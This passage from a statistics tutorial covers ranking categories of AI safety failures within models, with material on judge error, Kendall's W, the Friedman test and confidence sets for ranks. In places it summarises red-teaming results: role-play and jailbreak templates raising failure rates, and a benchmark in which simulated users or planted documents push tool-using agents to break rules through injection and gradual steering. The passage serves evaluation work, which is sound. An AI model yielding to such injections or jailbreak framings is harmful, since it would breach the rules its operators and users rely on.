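| Medical advice | 160 | 72 (45%) | 40 | 38 (95%) | 55% |
| Fraud | 40 | 18 (45%) | 160 | 152 (95%) | 85% |

Model D fails on 45% of plain prompts and 95% of role-play prompts regardless of subject, so the 30-point gap between fraud and medical advice comes entirely from the form of the prompts.

One remedy is to write matched prompts, with each request in both a plain and a role-play version. Each concept would then have 100 prompts of each form, and if model D failed on each form at the same rate as before, it would fail on 70% of the prompts for each concept. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of when models refuse, uses pairs of prompts about the same event or institution that differ only in the request. One asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade, so a difference in refusals within a pair can't be due to the topic.

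If the results are already in, regression can estimate the two effects together. Let F be 1 for a fraud prompt and 0 for a medical one, and let R be 1 for role-play and 0 for a plain prompt. The simplest model is

failure rate = a + b × F + g × R.

Without R, the best fit is a = 55 and b = 30, so fraud appears to add 30 points. With R, the best fit is a = 45, b = 0 and g = 50, so role-play adds 50 points and fraud adds none.

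Regression works here because both concepts have some prompts of each form. If all the fraud prompts were role-play and all the medical ones plain, no calculation could separate the effect of the concept from the effect of role-play. Regression also adjusts only for recorded properties, and this version assumes that role-play adds the same number of points to both concepts, which can easily be false. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports tests of AI agents on harmful tasks with inputs lengthened by random text. The effect on refusals differed between kinds of harm, and no kind was the most or least affected in every model. To allow for such differences, an evaluator can add a term for the combination F × R, or compare the concepts separately among short and long prompts.

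Whether to adjust depends on the question. If most real fraud requests are role-play, the unadjusted 85% may be a good forecast of how often model D will fail on them. The adjusted comparison is right for deciding whether the subject of fraud is itself a problem for the model.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss real failures and can flag acceptable responses. Let t be the share of real failures that it catches and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags, known as the false-positive rate. A true failure rate of p then appears as

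measured rate = t × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (t − f) × p.

If the judge marks the same share t of real failures and the same share f of non-failures as failures for every concept, and t is larger than f, the measured rate rises whenever the true rate does. The judge's errors then shrink the gaps between the concepts' rates but keep their order. The order can change when t or f differs between concepts, and this risk is greatest in a model that rarely fails.

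Suppose the rates in the invented table are the true ones and the judge catches 90% of failures on every concept. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses on every concept except self-harm, where it wrongly flags 6%, perhaps because a kind and sensible reply to someone in distress contains alarming words.

| Concept | Model A, true | Model A, measured | Model D, true | Model D, measured |
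|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 6 | 6.3 | 55 | 50.0 |
| Privacy | 4 | 4.6 | 60 | 54.4 |
| Defamation | 3 | 3.7 | 48 | 43.7 |
| Fraud | 2 | 2.8 | 85 | 76.7 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 6.8 | 40 | 39.6 |
| Weapons | 0.5 | 1.4 | 35 | 32.2 |

In model A, self-harm moves from fifth place to first, and about 12 of the 14 self-harm failures the judge reports are false alarms. Model D's order doesn't change, because its true failure rates are far enough apart and it gives fewer acceptable responses that the judge could wrongly flag.

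*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme case. If 0.1% of the content on a platform breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about half of the flagged items don't break it.

Automated graders make more errors on some subjects than on others. Hu and colleagues compared automated graders with human labels and found that when a GPT-5 grader labeled a response harmful, it was correct only 23% of the time. Among 329 grading errors, violence had the most false positives and sexual content had the most missed failures. Nearly half of the errors involved educational or explanatory text. A ranking based on this grader's labels would tend to put violence too high and sexual content too low.

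If evaluators know t and f, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language-model judges. For model A on self-harm it gives (6.84 − 6) / (90 − 6), or 1%, which is the true rate. But evaluators have to estimate t and f from responses that humans have labelled, and a small mistake can ruin the correction. If they estimate f at 7% instead of 6%, model A's corrected rate falls below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend items from catalogues, had only three human labels for estimating false positives on one catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates there were negative. The judge's error rate also ranged from 2.3% on one catalogue to 21.8% on another, so an estimate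 from one concept may be useless for another.

Estimates made on one model may not hold for another either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing them assumes the judge behaves the same way on every model's responses. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system. If t and f differ between models but not between concepts, ranking concepts within each model still gives the correct order, even though comparisons between models go wrong.

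Human labels aren't perfect either. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled 1,050 responses, and the judge agreed with the first person more than the second person did.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and had one judge apply them all to the same responses from six models. Between versions, the failure rate varied by 39.6 percentage points for copyright, by less than 6 points for most other categories, and not at all for harassment. Copyright had the highest average rate, at 17.5%, followed by cybercrime at 15.0%, so the wording could well decide which of the two has the higher failure rate. Zhang had no human labels,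 so the study can't show which version was most accurate.

### Test settings

Evaluators also choose how to phrase the task, how random the responses should be, how many worked examples to show and how to turn a response into a score. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, varied these settings for three open models on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, hate speech and excessive refusal. They used 48 combinations of settings on four of the benchmarks and 12 on the fifth. For each pair of models they counted how many combinations favoured each one. If N₊ combinations favour the first model and N₋ the second, out of N in total, their measure is

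flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / N.

A pair's flip rate is zero if no change of settings reverses the order of the two models, and it can be at most one half. On every benchmark, at least one pair had a flip rate above zero. The highest was 0.479, on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, where 23 of the 48 combinations of settings reversed the more common order. On XSTest, which measures excessive refusal, Li and colleagues could produce all six possible orders of the three models by changing only the settings.

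With only the most conventional settings, five of the six orders on XSTest were still possible, but the reversals on one of the two bias benchmarks disappeared. The three models were small and similar in size, and Li and colleagues ran them in a compressed form, so models that differ as much as A and D would probably keep their order.

Li and colleagues compared models, so their results don't show how often changing the settings reorders concepts. A setting could still reorder them if it affects some concepts more than others. Evaluators should use the same settings for every concept, report them in full, and repeat the ranking under a few reasonable alternatives.

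Results can change between runs with the same settings. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports two tests of the same four versions of a model, each with one response per prompt. One of the retrained versions had an unsafe rate 3 points above the original model's in one run and 5.5 points below it in the other. Having the judge regrade saved responses could not have revealed this, because the responses themselves had changed. The researchers collected eight responses to each prompt for their main analysis.

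## Ranking concepts within each model

Once the results are comparable, ranking them takes little arithmetic. Medical advice, at 6% in model A, and fraud, at 85% in model D, both get rank 1 because each has the highest failure rate in its model.

### The procedure

1. Choose one list of concepts and use it for every model.
2. Compute the conditional failure rate p(m, c) for each model m and concept c.
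3. Within each model, sort the concepts by failure rate and number them, giving rank 1 to the highest rate.
4. Give tied concepts the average of the places they fill. If self-harm and weapons both had a failure rate of 1% in model A, they would fill fifth and sixth place and each get 5.5.
5. If some models have fewer concepts than others, convert the ranks to percentiles.
6. Summarise each concept by its mean rank, its median rank and its lowest place, meaning the largest rank number it has in any model.

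For a model with n concepts, a rank of r becomes the percentile (r − 1) / (n − 1), so the concept with the highest failure rate is at 0% and the one with the lowest is at 100%. If model D had no result for medical advice, that concept would rank fourth by raw average but would still rank first by mean percentile, at 0%, ahead of privacy at 26%.

Percentiles can't correct for a list that leaves out mostly hard or mostly easy concepts. If all the models share enough concepts, it is safer to rank only those.

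### The invented table in ranks

Here is the invented table with each concept's rank in each model and the failure rate in brackets.

| Concept | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Mean rank | Median rank | Lowest place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1 (6%) | 1 (15%) | 1 (24%) | 3 (55%) | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Privacy | 2 (4%) | 2 (12%) | 3 (18%) | 2 (60%) | 2.25 | 2 | 3 |
| Defamation | 3 (3%) | 3 (9%) | 2 (20%) | 4 (48%) | 3.0 | 3 | 4 |
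| Fraud | 4 (2%) | 4 (6%) | 4 (10%) | 1 (85%) | 3.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-harm | 5 (1%) | 5 (4%) | 5 (8%) | 5 (40%) | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Weapons | 6 (0.5%) | 6 (2%) | 6 (5%) | 6 (35%) | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |

Fraud ranks first by raw average but fourth by mean rank. Model D's 30-point gap between fraud and medical advice counts as only two places in the ranking, while medical advice ranks three places above fraud in each of models A, B and C.

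The three summaries suit different purposes. The mean uses a concept's rank in every model, the median ignores a single outlier, and the lowest rank shows whether the concept ranks high in all the models. Medical advice and privacy never rank below third. None of the summaries describes fraud well. Its mean of 3.25 might suggest that it ranks second or third in some models, but it does so in none, and its median of 4 hides its rank in model D. Reports that give mean ranks should also include the full rows.

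### Why the overall failure rate drops out

Suppose that each concept c has a hardness h(c) which is the same for every model, and that each model m converts hardness into a failure rate in its own way:

p(m, c) = g_m(h(c)).

The functions g_m can differ as much as we like, provided each is strictly increasing, so that a harder concept always has a higher failure rate. Take any two concepts c and d, with c the harder. Then h(c) > h(d), and because g_m is strictly increasing,

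g_m(h(c)) > g_m(h(d)), which means p(m, c) > p(m, d).

This holds for every model, so they all rank c ahead of d. Because the same is true of every other pair of concepts, all the models produce the same ranks, whether they fail on 3% of prompts or 50%.

Models A and B illustrate the proof. Their ranks are identical, even though neither multiplying by a constant nor adding a constant would turn one column into the other. Model B's failure rates are 2.5 to 4 times model A's, and the gaps range from 1.5 to 9 percentage points.

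Other adjustments assume more than ranking does. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave 12 models the same 400 harmful requests twice, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. The templates raised the success rate by 7.6 to 59.0 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of failure, the rises were much more even, from 1.7 to 2.9. Removing the differences between these models by subtraction would require the right scale, and even on the log-odds scale the rises are only roughly equal. Ranking requires only that requests inside templates succeed more often than plain ones, which was true of all 12 models.

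A model's ranks depend only on the order of its failure rates, so they stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of those rates, such as converting them to odds or taking logarithms.

Ranking also gives every model the same weight. With six concepts and no ties, each model's ranks are the numbers from 1 to 6, which add up to 21. Model D accounts for 68% of all the percentage points in the table but only a quarter of the ranks. With four models, a change in one model's ranking can shift a concept's mean rank by at most 1.25 places, which happens if the concept moves from last to first.

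Ties are an exception, because they bring a model's ranks closer together. If a model has the same failure rate on every concept, each concept gets a rank of 3.5 and the model has no effect on the order. This would happen with the two models in *AIR-BENCH Live* that scored a perfect 1.00 in every category. It is better to leave such a model out of the ranking and report the omission, because it has no order to compare.

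### Models with different orders

Assuming a common hardness, p(m, c) = g_m(h(c)), is equivalent to assuming that the concepts have the same order in every model. If they do, we can always find values of h and increasing functions g_m that reproduce the table exactly. This is impossible if a pair of concepts has opposite orders in two models.

Model D's fraud rate breaks this assumption, because fraud ranks ahead of medical advice in model D and behind it in the other three models. Ranking limits how much this exception can distort the summary, but it can't remove the exception and shouldn't. Perhaps model D's developers trained it on many sales scripts. Whatever the cause, the weakness is specific to model D and doesn't suggest that fraud is hard in general.

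The assumption fails for real models too. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) measures how often harmful requests succeed after testers rewrite them in other styles. Requests about indiscriminate weapons never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, so weapons tied for last among the 15 hazards. Against GPT-5.4 Mini, they succeeded 33.3% of the time, more often than requests about any other hazard. Averaging the two models' ranks would put weapons somewhere in the middle, which is wrong for both models.

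Sometimes one group of models shares an order of difficulty that other models don't. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on six types of finance question and concluded that difficulty is consistent across model architectures. Their accuracy figures for complete English questions support this for the five general-purpose models, which all have the same order, from complex calculation (hardest) to statistical methods (easiest). But DISC-FinLLM, a model specialised in finance, did worst on statistical methods (2.9% correct) and best on simple calculation, the second-hardest type for the general-purpose models.

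### Kendall's W

Statisticians have used ranks in this way since the 1930s. In 1937 Milton Friedman proposed replacing measurements with ranks to avoid assuming that the measurements were normally distributed. Two years later Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith described how to measure agreement when several judges rank the same items, such as wines. Here the models correspond to the judges and the concepts to the items being ranked.

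Their measure, Kendall's W, starts from each concept's total of ranks. In the invented table the totals are 6, 9, 12, 13, 20 and 24, with an average of 14. If the models disagreed completely, the totals would all be near 14. If they agreed perfectly, the totals would be 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Let R(c) be the total for concept c and R̄ the average total. The spread of the totals is

S = Σ (R(c) − R̄)² = 64 + 25 + 4 + 1 + 36 + 100 = 230.

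With M models and n concepts, perfect agreement gives M²(n³ − n)/12, which is 280 for four models and six concepts. W is the actual spread divided by this maximum:

W = 12S / (M²(n³ − n)) = 230 / 280 = 0.82.

A W of 0.82 is high, but a low W is harder to read than the range from 0 to 1 suggests. Random rankings don't produce a W of exactly 0. They produce 1/M on average, so four models ranking at random would average 0.25, and two would average 0.5. One can allow for this by converting W to the average correlation between pairs of models:

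average correlation = (M × W − 1) / (M − 1).

The correlation here is Spearman's, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for random ones. In the invented table, the average correlation between pairs of models is (4 × 0.82 − 1) / 3, or 0.76. The correlation is 1 between models A and B and 0.49 between models C and D.

W also doesn't show where the models agree. Self-harm and weapons rank fifth and sixth in every model, and together they contribute 136 of the 230 in the sum of squared deviations. If we rank only the other four concepts, W falls to 0.375. The models agree strongly about which concepts have the lowest failure rates but much less about which have the highest, which is usually what the evaluator wants to know.

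A high W also does not mean that the order is worth knowing. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which uses W to compare how six neural networks rank six attacks, points out that W is highest for quantities that do not depend on the networks. For example, harder prompts for one concept can raise W.

### The Friedman test

The Friedman test uses the same totals to ask how surprising the agreement would be if each model had put the concepts in a random order. Its statistic is

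Q = M(n − 1)W = 4 × 5 × 0.82 = 16.4.

If the orders were random, Q would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom for large tables. With 5 degrees of freedom, the probability of a value of 16.4 or more is about 0.006, so random orders are a poor explanation of the invented table. This doesn't show that all the models share one order, which we know they don't, or that any particular pair of concepts is in the right order.

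The chi-squared approximation is poor with only four models. If all four ranked the six concepts identically, Q would be 20, and the approximation would give a probability of about 0.001. The true probability is much smaller. Six concepts have 720 possible orders, so the other three models would all match the first by chance only once in 720³, or about 373 million, tries. Because the approximation is far too conservative here, the evaluator should use exact or simulated probabilities for a small table. Neither method accounts for errors in the failure rates behind the ranks, which need a separate check.

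The largest possible value of Q is M(n − 1), which can be used to check published results. Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, compared six harm categories in four models and reported a Friedman statistic of 30.64 with 5 degrees of freedom. Ranking six categories within four models gives a Q of at most 20, so the test must have ranked the categories within at least seven units, perhaps combinations of a model and a type of attack.

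Ranking the concepts within each of the four models gives a weaker result. The published table contains 24 failure rates but only five different values, and GPT-3.5 has the same rate, 7.14%, on four of the six concepts. With these ties, W can't reach 1 unless we correct it. The correction subtracts M(t³ − t) from the denominator, M²(n³ − n), for each group of t tied concepts. It raises W from 0.42 to 0.53, which gives a Q of 10.6 and a probability of about 0.06. Downey-Webb and colleagues reported a probability of less than 0.001.

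They also made malicious use the top priority for new defences because it had the highest average failure rate, 10.7%, compared with 8.0% for information and safety. GPT-4's malicious-use rate of 21.4% makes up half of the total across models, while Llama-2 had no failures in that category. The two categories have almost equal mean ranks, 2.25 and 2.4.

Machine-learning researchers know the Friedman test mainly from Janez Demšar's 2006 paper on comparing classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. Demšar recommended ranking the classifiers within each data set and averaging each classifier's ranks. *SHARP* (2026) does the same with 11 language models, ranking them within each prompt by a measure of social harm. Ranking within prompts shows which model is safest and keeps a few very risky prompts from dominating the comparison. To find the hardest concept, one instead ranks the concepts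 within each model.

### Published rankings of failures

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale. They tested 61 language model configurations in ten languages and ranked 18 categories of harm within each configuration. Child abuse had a median rank of 2, and requests for personal information had a median rank of 18. W was 0.465, which gives a Friedman statistic of 482 (61 × 17 × 0.465).

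Some categories have nearly the same failure rate but very different ranks. Pooled over all configurations, the failure rate was 8.5% for bullying and harassment and 8.4% for fraud and deception, but the median rank was 15 for bullying and 7 for fraud. This is probably because a minority of configurations failed very often on bullying while most seldom did. Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, so a few configurations could easily have largely determined the pooled rate. Someone working on a typical configuration would do better to start with fraud.

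The average correlation between the 61 configurations was moderate, at about 0.46. This may overstate how much different models agree, because the configurations are variants of only 16 base models, run with different settings for response randomness.

Agreement was much closer in *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark uses a simulated user or a planted document to try to make an AI agent break a rule during a long conversation in which the agent uses tools. The researchers tested 13 models and sorted the attacks into five groups. Here are the failure rates for four of the models, in percent, with mean ranks calculated from all 13.

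| Attack group | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Mean rank, 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool composition | 3 | 28 | 48 | 66 | 1.0 |
| Environment injection | 2 | 24 | 44 | 61 | 2.5 |
| Persistent context | 2 | 22 | 41 | 58 | 2.7 |
| Gradual steering | 2 | 20 | 39 | 57 | 3.8 |
| State or authorization | 1 | 18 | 36 | 53 | 5.0 |

In all 13 models, the failure rate was highest for tool composition, in which several tool actions that each look reasonable add up to a violation, and lowest for attacks on the agent's permissions or on the state of its environment. The rankings for Mistral Large 3 and GPT-4o are identical, even though Mistral Large 3 fails more often on its best group than GPT-4o does on its worst. W is 0.91 for the 13 models, or 0.93 after correcting for ties.

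The raw averages give the same order, from 26.5% for tool composition to 18.8% for state or authorization, but ranking within each model shows a small exception. Environment injection ranks second in all eight models with overall failure rates of 12% or more. Persistent context ranks second in four of the five safer models, and the fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a tie. The order of these two groups may change as models get safer, which would not happen if each group had a single hardness common to all models. The exception may also be chance, since the gap between the two groups is only one percentage point in each of the four models.

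Asif and colleagues ran each attack only in scenarios that had the tools and permissions it needed, so part of tool composition's lead may come from the tasks it was tested on.

A second case covers models that rarely fail. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, "harm and misuse" was the broad category with the highest attack success rate in each of seven models, excluding one category with a single test request. The rates ranged from 0.5% to 17%. The pattern across categories was different on the study's other set of prompts, so a category that ranks first in every model on one test may not rank first on another.

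### What the ranks leave out

Ranks discard the size of the gaps between concepts. The failure rate for fraud is 25 points higher than for privacy in model D, and the rate for self-harm is half a point higher than for weapons in model A, but each gap counts as one place. This matters to a developer who is working on one model and wants to know whether its worst concept stands out. It matters less when comparing models, because the size of a gap depends on whether one measures it in points, ratios or odds. Evaluators can recover the gaps by printing the failure rates next to the ranks.

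Neither ranks nor failure rates account for how much harm each failure does. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on simple pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

Multiplying each failure rate by a severity weight before ranking makes the ranks depend on the model's overall failure rate again. Suppose a weapons failure counts five times as much as a failure on medical advice. The weighted figures for weapons and medical advice are 2.5 and 6 in model A, and 10 and 15 in model B, so medical advice still ranks higher. In model C they are 25 and 24, and in model D 175 and 55, so weapons ranks higher. Before the weighting, medical advice ranked higher in all four models. The weighted figures may be the right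 ones for estimating the harm that one model would do, but they no longer give the same order of difficulty in every model.

Concepts can also be ranked by severe failures alone, which can change the order a great deal. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), which tested 18 models on harmful requests in Bengali, self-harm had the lowest failure rate of 17 categories under a loose definition of failure (40.9%) and the highest under a strict one (25.9%). The models apparently tended either to refuse self-harm requests or to comply in full. These figures pool all the models, so the categories would have to be ranked within each model to see how many show this reversal.

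**Progress.** If model D's developers halved all its failure rates, its failures would drop from 646 to 323, but its ranks would stay the same. A concept's rank can also get worse when the model's behaviour on that concept hasn't changed. If the developers reduced only the fraud failure rate, from 85% to 30%, fraud would drop from first place to sixth and the other five concepts would each move up one. Weapons would go from sixth to fifth, as if it had become harder, although its failure rate would still be 35%.

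A developer should therefore never use a rank as a target, because some concept always ranks first, even in a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts. Comparing results over time requires the failure rates, measured on the same prompts with the same judge.

All of these losses are easy to limit by publishing the failure rates and the number of prompts beside the ranks. For example, "Medical advice ranks first in model A" is less alarming when the reader can see that the model failed on 12 of 200 medical advice prompts.

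## Checking that the ranks are not chance

The Friedman test takes each model's order of concepts as given. But a fresh set of 200 prompts on each concept would give somewhat different failure rates, so a model's ranks can change even if the model, the judge and the rules stay the same.

### Equal steps and unequal evidence

In model A, medical advice ranks one place above privacy because the model failed 12 times on medical advice and 8 times on privacy, with 200 prompts each. In model D, fraud also ranks one place above privacy, but the counts are 170 and 120.

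A standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. For the difference between two failure rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n separate prompts, it is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance only 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. Model A's difference is 2 points with a standard error of 2.2, which puts it 0.9 standard errors from zero. Model D's is 25 points with a standard error of 4.3, or 5.8 standard errors from zero, so only model D's difference is significant. Even if model A's true rates were 6% and 4%, privacy would come out ahead in about 15% of tests this size and tie in another 6%.

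We can use the same formula to find how many prompts model A would need. Suppose we want an 80% chance of a significant result when the true rates are 6% and 4%. The true difference must then be 1.96 standard errors, to reach the threshold, plus another 0.84, so that the result clears the threshold in 80% of tests. Setting the difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,860 prompts per concept.

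That is more than nine times as many as the test had. For model D's 85% and 60%, fewer than 50 prompts per concept would be enough.

### Models that rarely fail

Ranks are least reliable for the safest models, because low failure rates take more prompts to tell apart. If model A's two rates were a tenth as high, at 0.6% and 0.4%, the requirement would rise to about 19,500 prompts per concept.

With only 200 prompts per concept, many concepts would have no failures. If a concept's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 30% for a rate of 0.6% and 200 prompts. If all six of model A's rates fell to a tenth of their current values, the whole test would produce about three failures, and on average 3.7 of the six concepts would tie at zero. One chance failure could then move a concept from tied for last to near the top. Zero failures in 200 prompts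 is also weak evidence of safety, since a concept with a true rate of 1.5% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

Collecting more responses to the same prompts helps less than one might expect. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small models on 5,694 harmful prompts, collecting five responses per prompt in one run and 150 in a later, separate run. Google's Gemma 3n E4B gave unsafe responses 0.63% of the time in both runs, but the number of prompts with at least one observed failure rose from 84 to 290. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the unsafe rate went from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of failing prompts rose from 771 to 1,554.

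The prompts belong to 314 narrow risk categories, with about 18 prompts in each. Gemma's 84 failing prompts came from at most 84 categories, so at least 230 categories tied at zero failures in the first run. After 150 responses per prompt, at least 24 were still tied at zero. Some of the observed failures may be judging errors, because the automated judge and a human agreed on only 80% of the 200 responses they both scored.

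All of Gemma's observed failures in the longer run came from 5% of the prompts, which failed about 12% of the time on average. When failures cluster like this, the choice of prompts matters a great deal. If evaluators collect k responses to each of n prompts, the variance of a concept's failure rate (the square of its standard error) is

variance = B/n + W/(nk),

where B measures how much the prompts differ in their chance of failure and W measures the randomness of responses to the same prompt. Collecting more responses shrinks only the second term. Writing more prompts shrinks both, so it is usually the better way to firm up a ranking.

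Evaluators can also collect extra responses to the prompts most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict which prompts had hidden failures after the first run. The top-ranked tenth of prompts contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's. This finds failures efficiently, but Broadwater and Broadwater warn against treating the failure rate among the selected prompts as the rate for the whole set. A concept that received more of these extra responses would look harder than it is.

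### The lesson of league tables

Statisticians met the same problem when governments began ranking schools and hospitals. In the classic discussion, *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) examined 325 schools and colleges by their results in A-levels, the exams that end secondary school in England. After adjusting for students' earlier grades, they estimated that about two thirds of all pairs of schools could not be told apart.

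Their surgery example is closer to the case of a safe model, because deaths were rare. New York State had published risk-adjusted death rates for 87 named heart surgeons, and Goldstein and Spiegelhalter looked at 17 of them. Six of the 284 patients treated by the surgeon with the second-lowest rate had died. That surgeon's adjusted rate was 1.54%, but the 95% interval (0.56% to 3.34%) included the state average of 2.99%. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter calculated intervals for the ranks, they could confidently place only five of the 17 surgeons in the upper or lower half of the list.

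In one year, 46% of the state's surgeons moved from one half of the ranking to the other. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought this was inevitable when the surgeons performed about equally well, though critics took it as a sign that the risk adjustment was faulty. Similarly, a concept may jump several places between two versions of a safe model because the model fails at about the same rate on many concepts.

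They also warned about regression to the mean. A concept that ranks first in a small test probably got there partly by bad luck, so its failure rate will tend to fall on fresh prompts even if nobody has improved the model. If a developer retrains a model on its worst concept and the rate then drops, some of that drop may be regression to the mean rather than an effect of the retraining.

### Intervals for ranks

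The simplest way to show the uncertainty is to resample the prompts, a method that statisticians call the bootstrap.

1. For each concept, draw 200 prompts at random from its 200, allowing repeats.
2. Use the same draw for every model, since all the models answered the same prompts and a strange prompt may have affected them all.
3. Recompute the failure rates, each model's ranks and the mean ranks.
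4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the middle 95% of the ranks for each concept.

*TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests for AI agents from records of their real use, provides an example in which the items ranked are models. Its developers resampled 107 benchmarks 5,000 times, and the nine models fell into three groups. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first in 99.9% of the resamples, the next four models had intervals within ranks 2 to 5, and the last four had intervals within ranks 6 to 9.

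Two models' pass rates can differ by more than chance even when their intervals overlap, as *TraceDance* also shows. GPT-5.6 Sol, in fifth place, had an interval from 23.4% to 31.1%, and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, in sixth, had one from 19.5% to 27.7%. The difference between their pass rates was 3.7 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.4, which excludes zero. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) likewise favours intervals for ranks, built from tests of the differences, over intervals for each score.

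Resampled ranks can look more precise than they are when several true failure rates are nearly equal. Suppose six concepts have the same true failure rate. In any one test, some will fail more often than others by chance. Resampling treats the observed rates as the true ones, so a concept that happened to fail less often will seldom rank first in the resamples, even though its true rate is tied for first.

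Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, proved that this is a serious fault. They considered a one-sided 95% interval for an item's best possible rank when all the true values are equal. The interval contains the true rank 95% of the time with two items, but less often with more, and the percentage falls towards zero as the list grows. By their argument, it is below 84% for six items.

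*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) explains in its review of methods that Bayesian intervals also have trouble near ties. One fix when resampling is to draw fewer prompts than the test contains, which makes the resamples more variable. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies this to leaderboards, in one example drawing 268 from 500 tasks. Two models with true success rates of 50% and 50.5% remained hard to rank, as they should with so little data.

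**Confidence sets.** Mogstad and colleagues avoid the problem by testing the differences between rates and then counting. To find the possible ranks of medical advice in model A:

1. Calculate the difference between medical advice and each of the other five concepts, with its standard error.
2. Choose a multiplier large enough that all five intervals will be right together 95% of the time. Mogstad and colleagues find it by simulation. A simple and slightly cautious choice for five comparisons is 2.58 instead of 1.96.
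3. Count the concepts with clearly higher rates. There are none, so the best possible rank is 1.
4. Count the concepts with clearly lower rates. There are two, self-harm and weapons, so the worst possible rank is 6 − 2 = 4.

Here are the results for models A and D.

| Concept | Model A, rank | Model A, possible ranks | Model D, rank | Model D, possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1 | 1–4 | 3 | 2–4 |
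| Privacy | 2 | 1–6 | 2 | 2–4 |
| Defamation | 3 | 1–6 | 4 | 2–5 |
| Fraud | 4 | 1–6 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 5 | 2–6 | 5 | 4–6 |
| Weapons | 6 | 2–6 | 6 | 5–6 |

The top-ranked concept in model D is practically certain to be first. In model A, privacy, defamation and fraud could each have any rank. Each concept's set of possible ranks has 95% confidence on its own. To be 95% confident in all six sets at once, we have to allow for all 15 pairs of concepts, which raises the multiplier to about 2.94 and widens the set for medical advice in model A to 1–5.

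Even this calculation makes model A's ranks look more certain than they are, because it assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when a concept has one or two failures. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact method for ranking political parties in polls, which also works approximately for rare failures. If two concepts have equal true rates and equal numbers of prompts, each failure is equally likely to come from either concept, like a coin toss. Medical advice and self-harm have 14 failures between them, 12 of them on medical advice. A fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 14 tosses 0.65% of the time. Because the method corrects for making several comparisons, this figure would have to be 0.56% or less to rank medical advice above self-harm. Medical advice therefore ranks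 reliably above only weapons, and its possible ranks are again 1–5.

The free software package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) carries out both methods. It can also list every item that might belong to the top two or three, which is useful to a developer deciding what to repair first.

These methods sometimes show that a ranking contains almost no information. Mogstad and colleagues applied their method to 397 neighbourhoods around Seattle, ranked by how well children from poor families do later in life. A housing experiment had used estimates of this kind to steer families towards the top third. At 95% confidence, the neighbourhood in last place could have been among the best four, and the one in seventh place could have been among the worst four. Mogstad and colleagues explained that people can expect too much from the data.

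### Small samples and groups of concepts

A concept with few prompts can easily rank first by chance. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter found the same problem with rankings of fertility clinics, which may unfairly penalise or credit clinics with few cases.

Suppose the testers also gave model A ten copyright prompts and it failed on one. Copyright would have a failure rate of 10% and rank first, ahead of medical advice at 6%. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each rate towards the model's overall rate, and it pulls hardest where there are few prompts:

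shrunk rate = (failures + k × overall rate) / (prompts + k).

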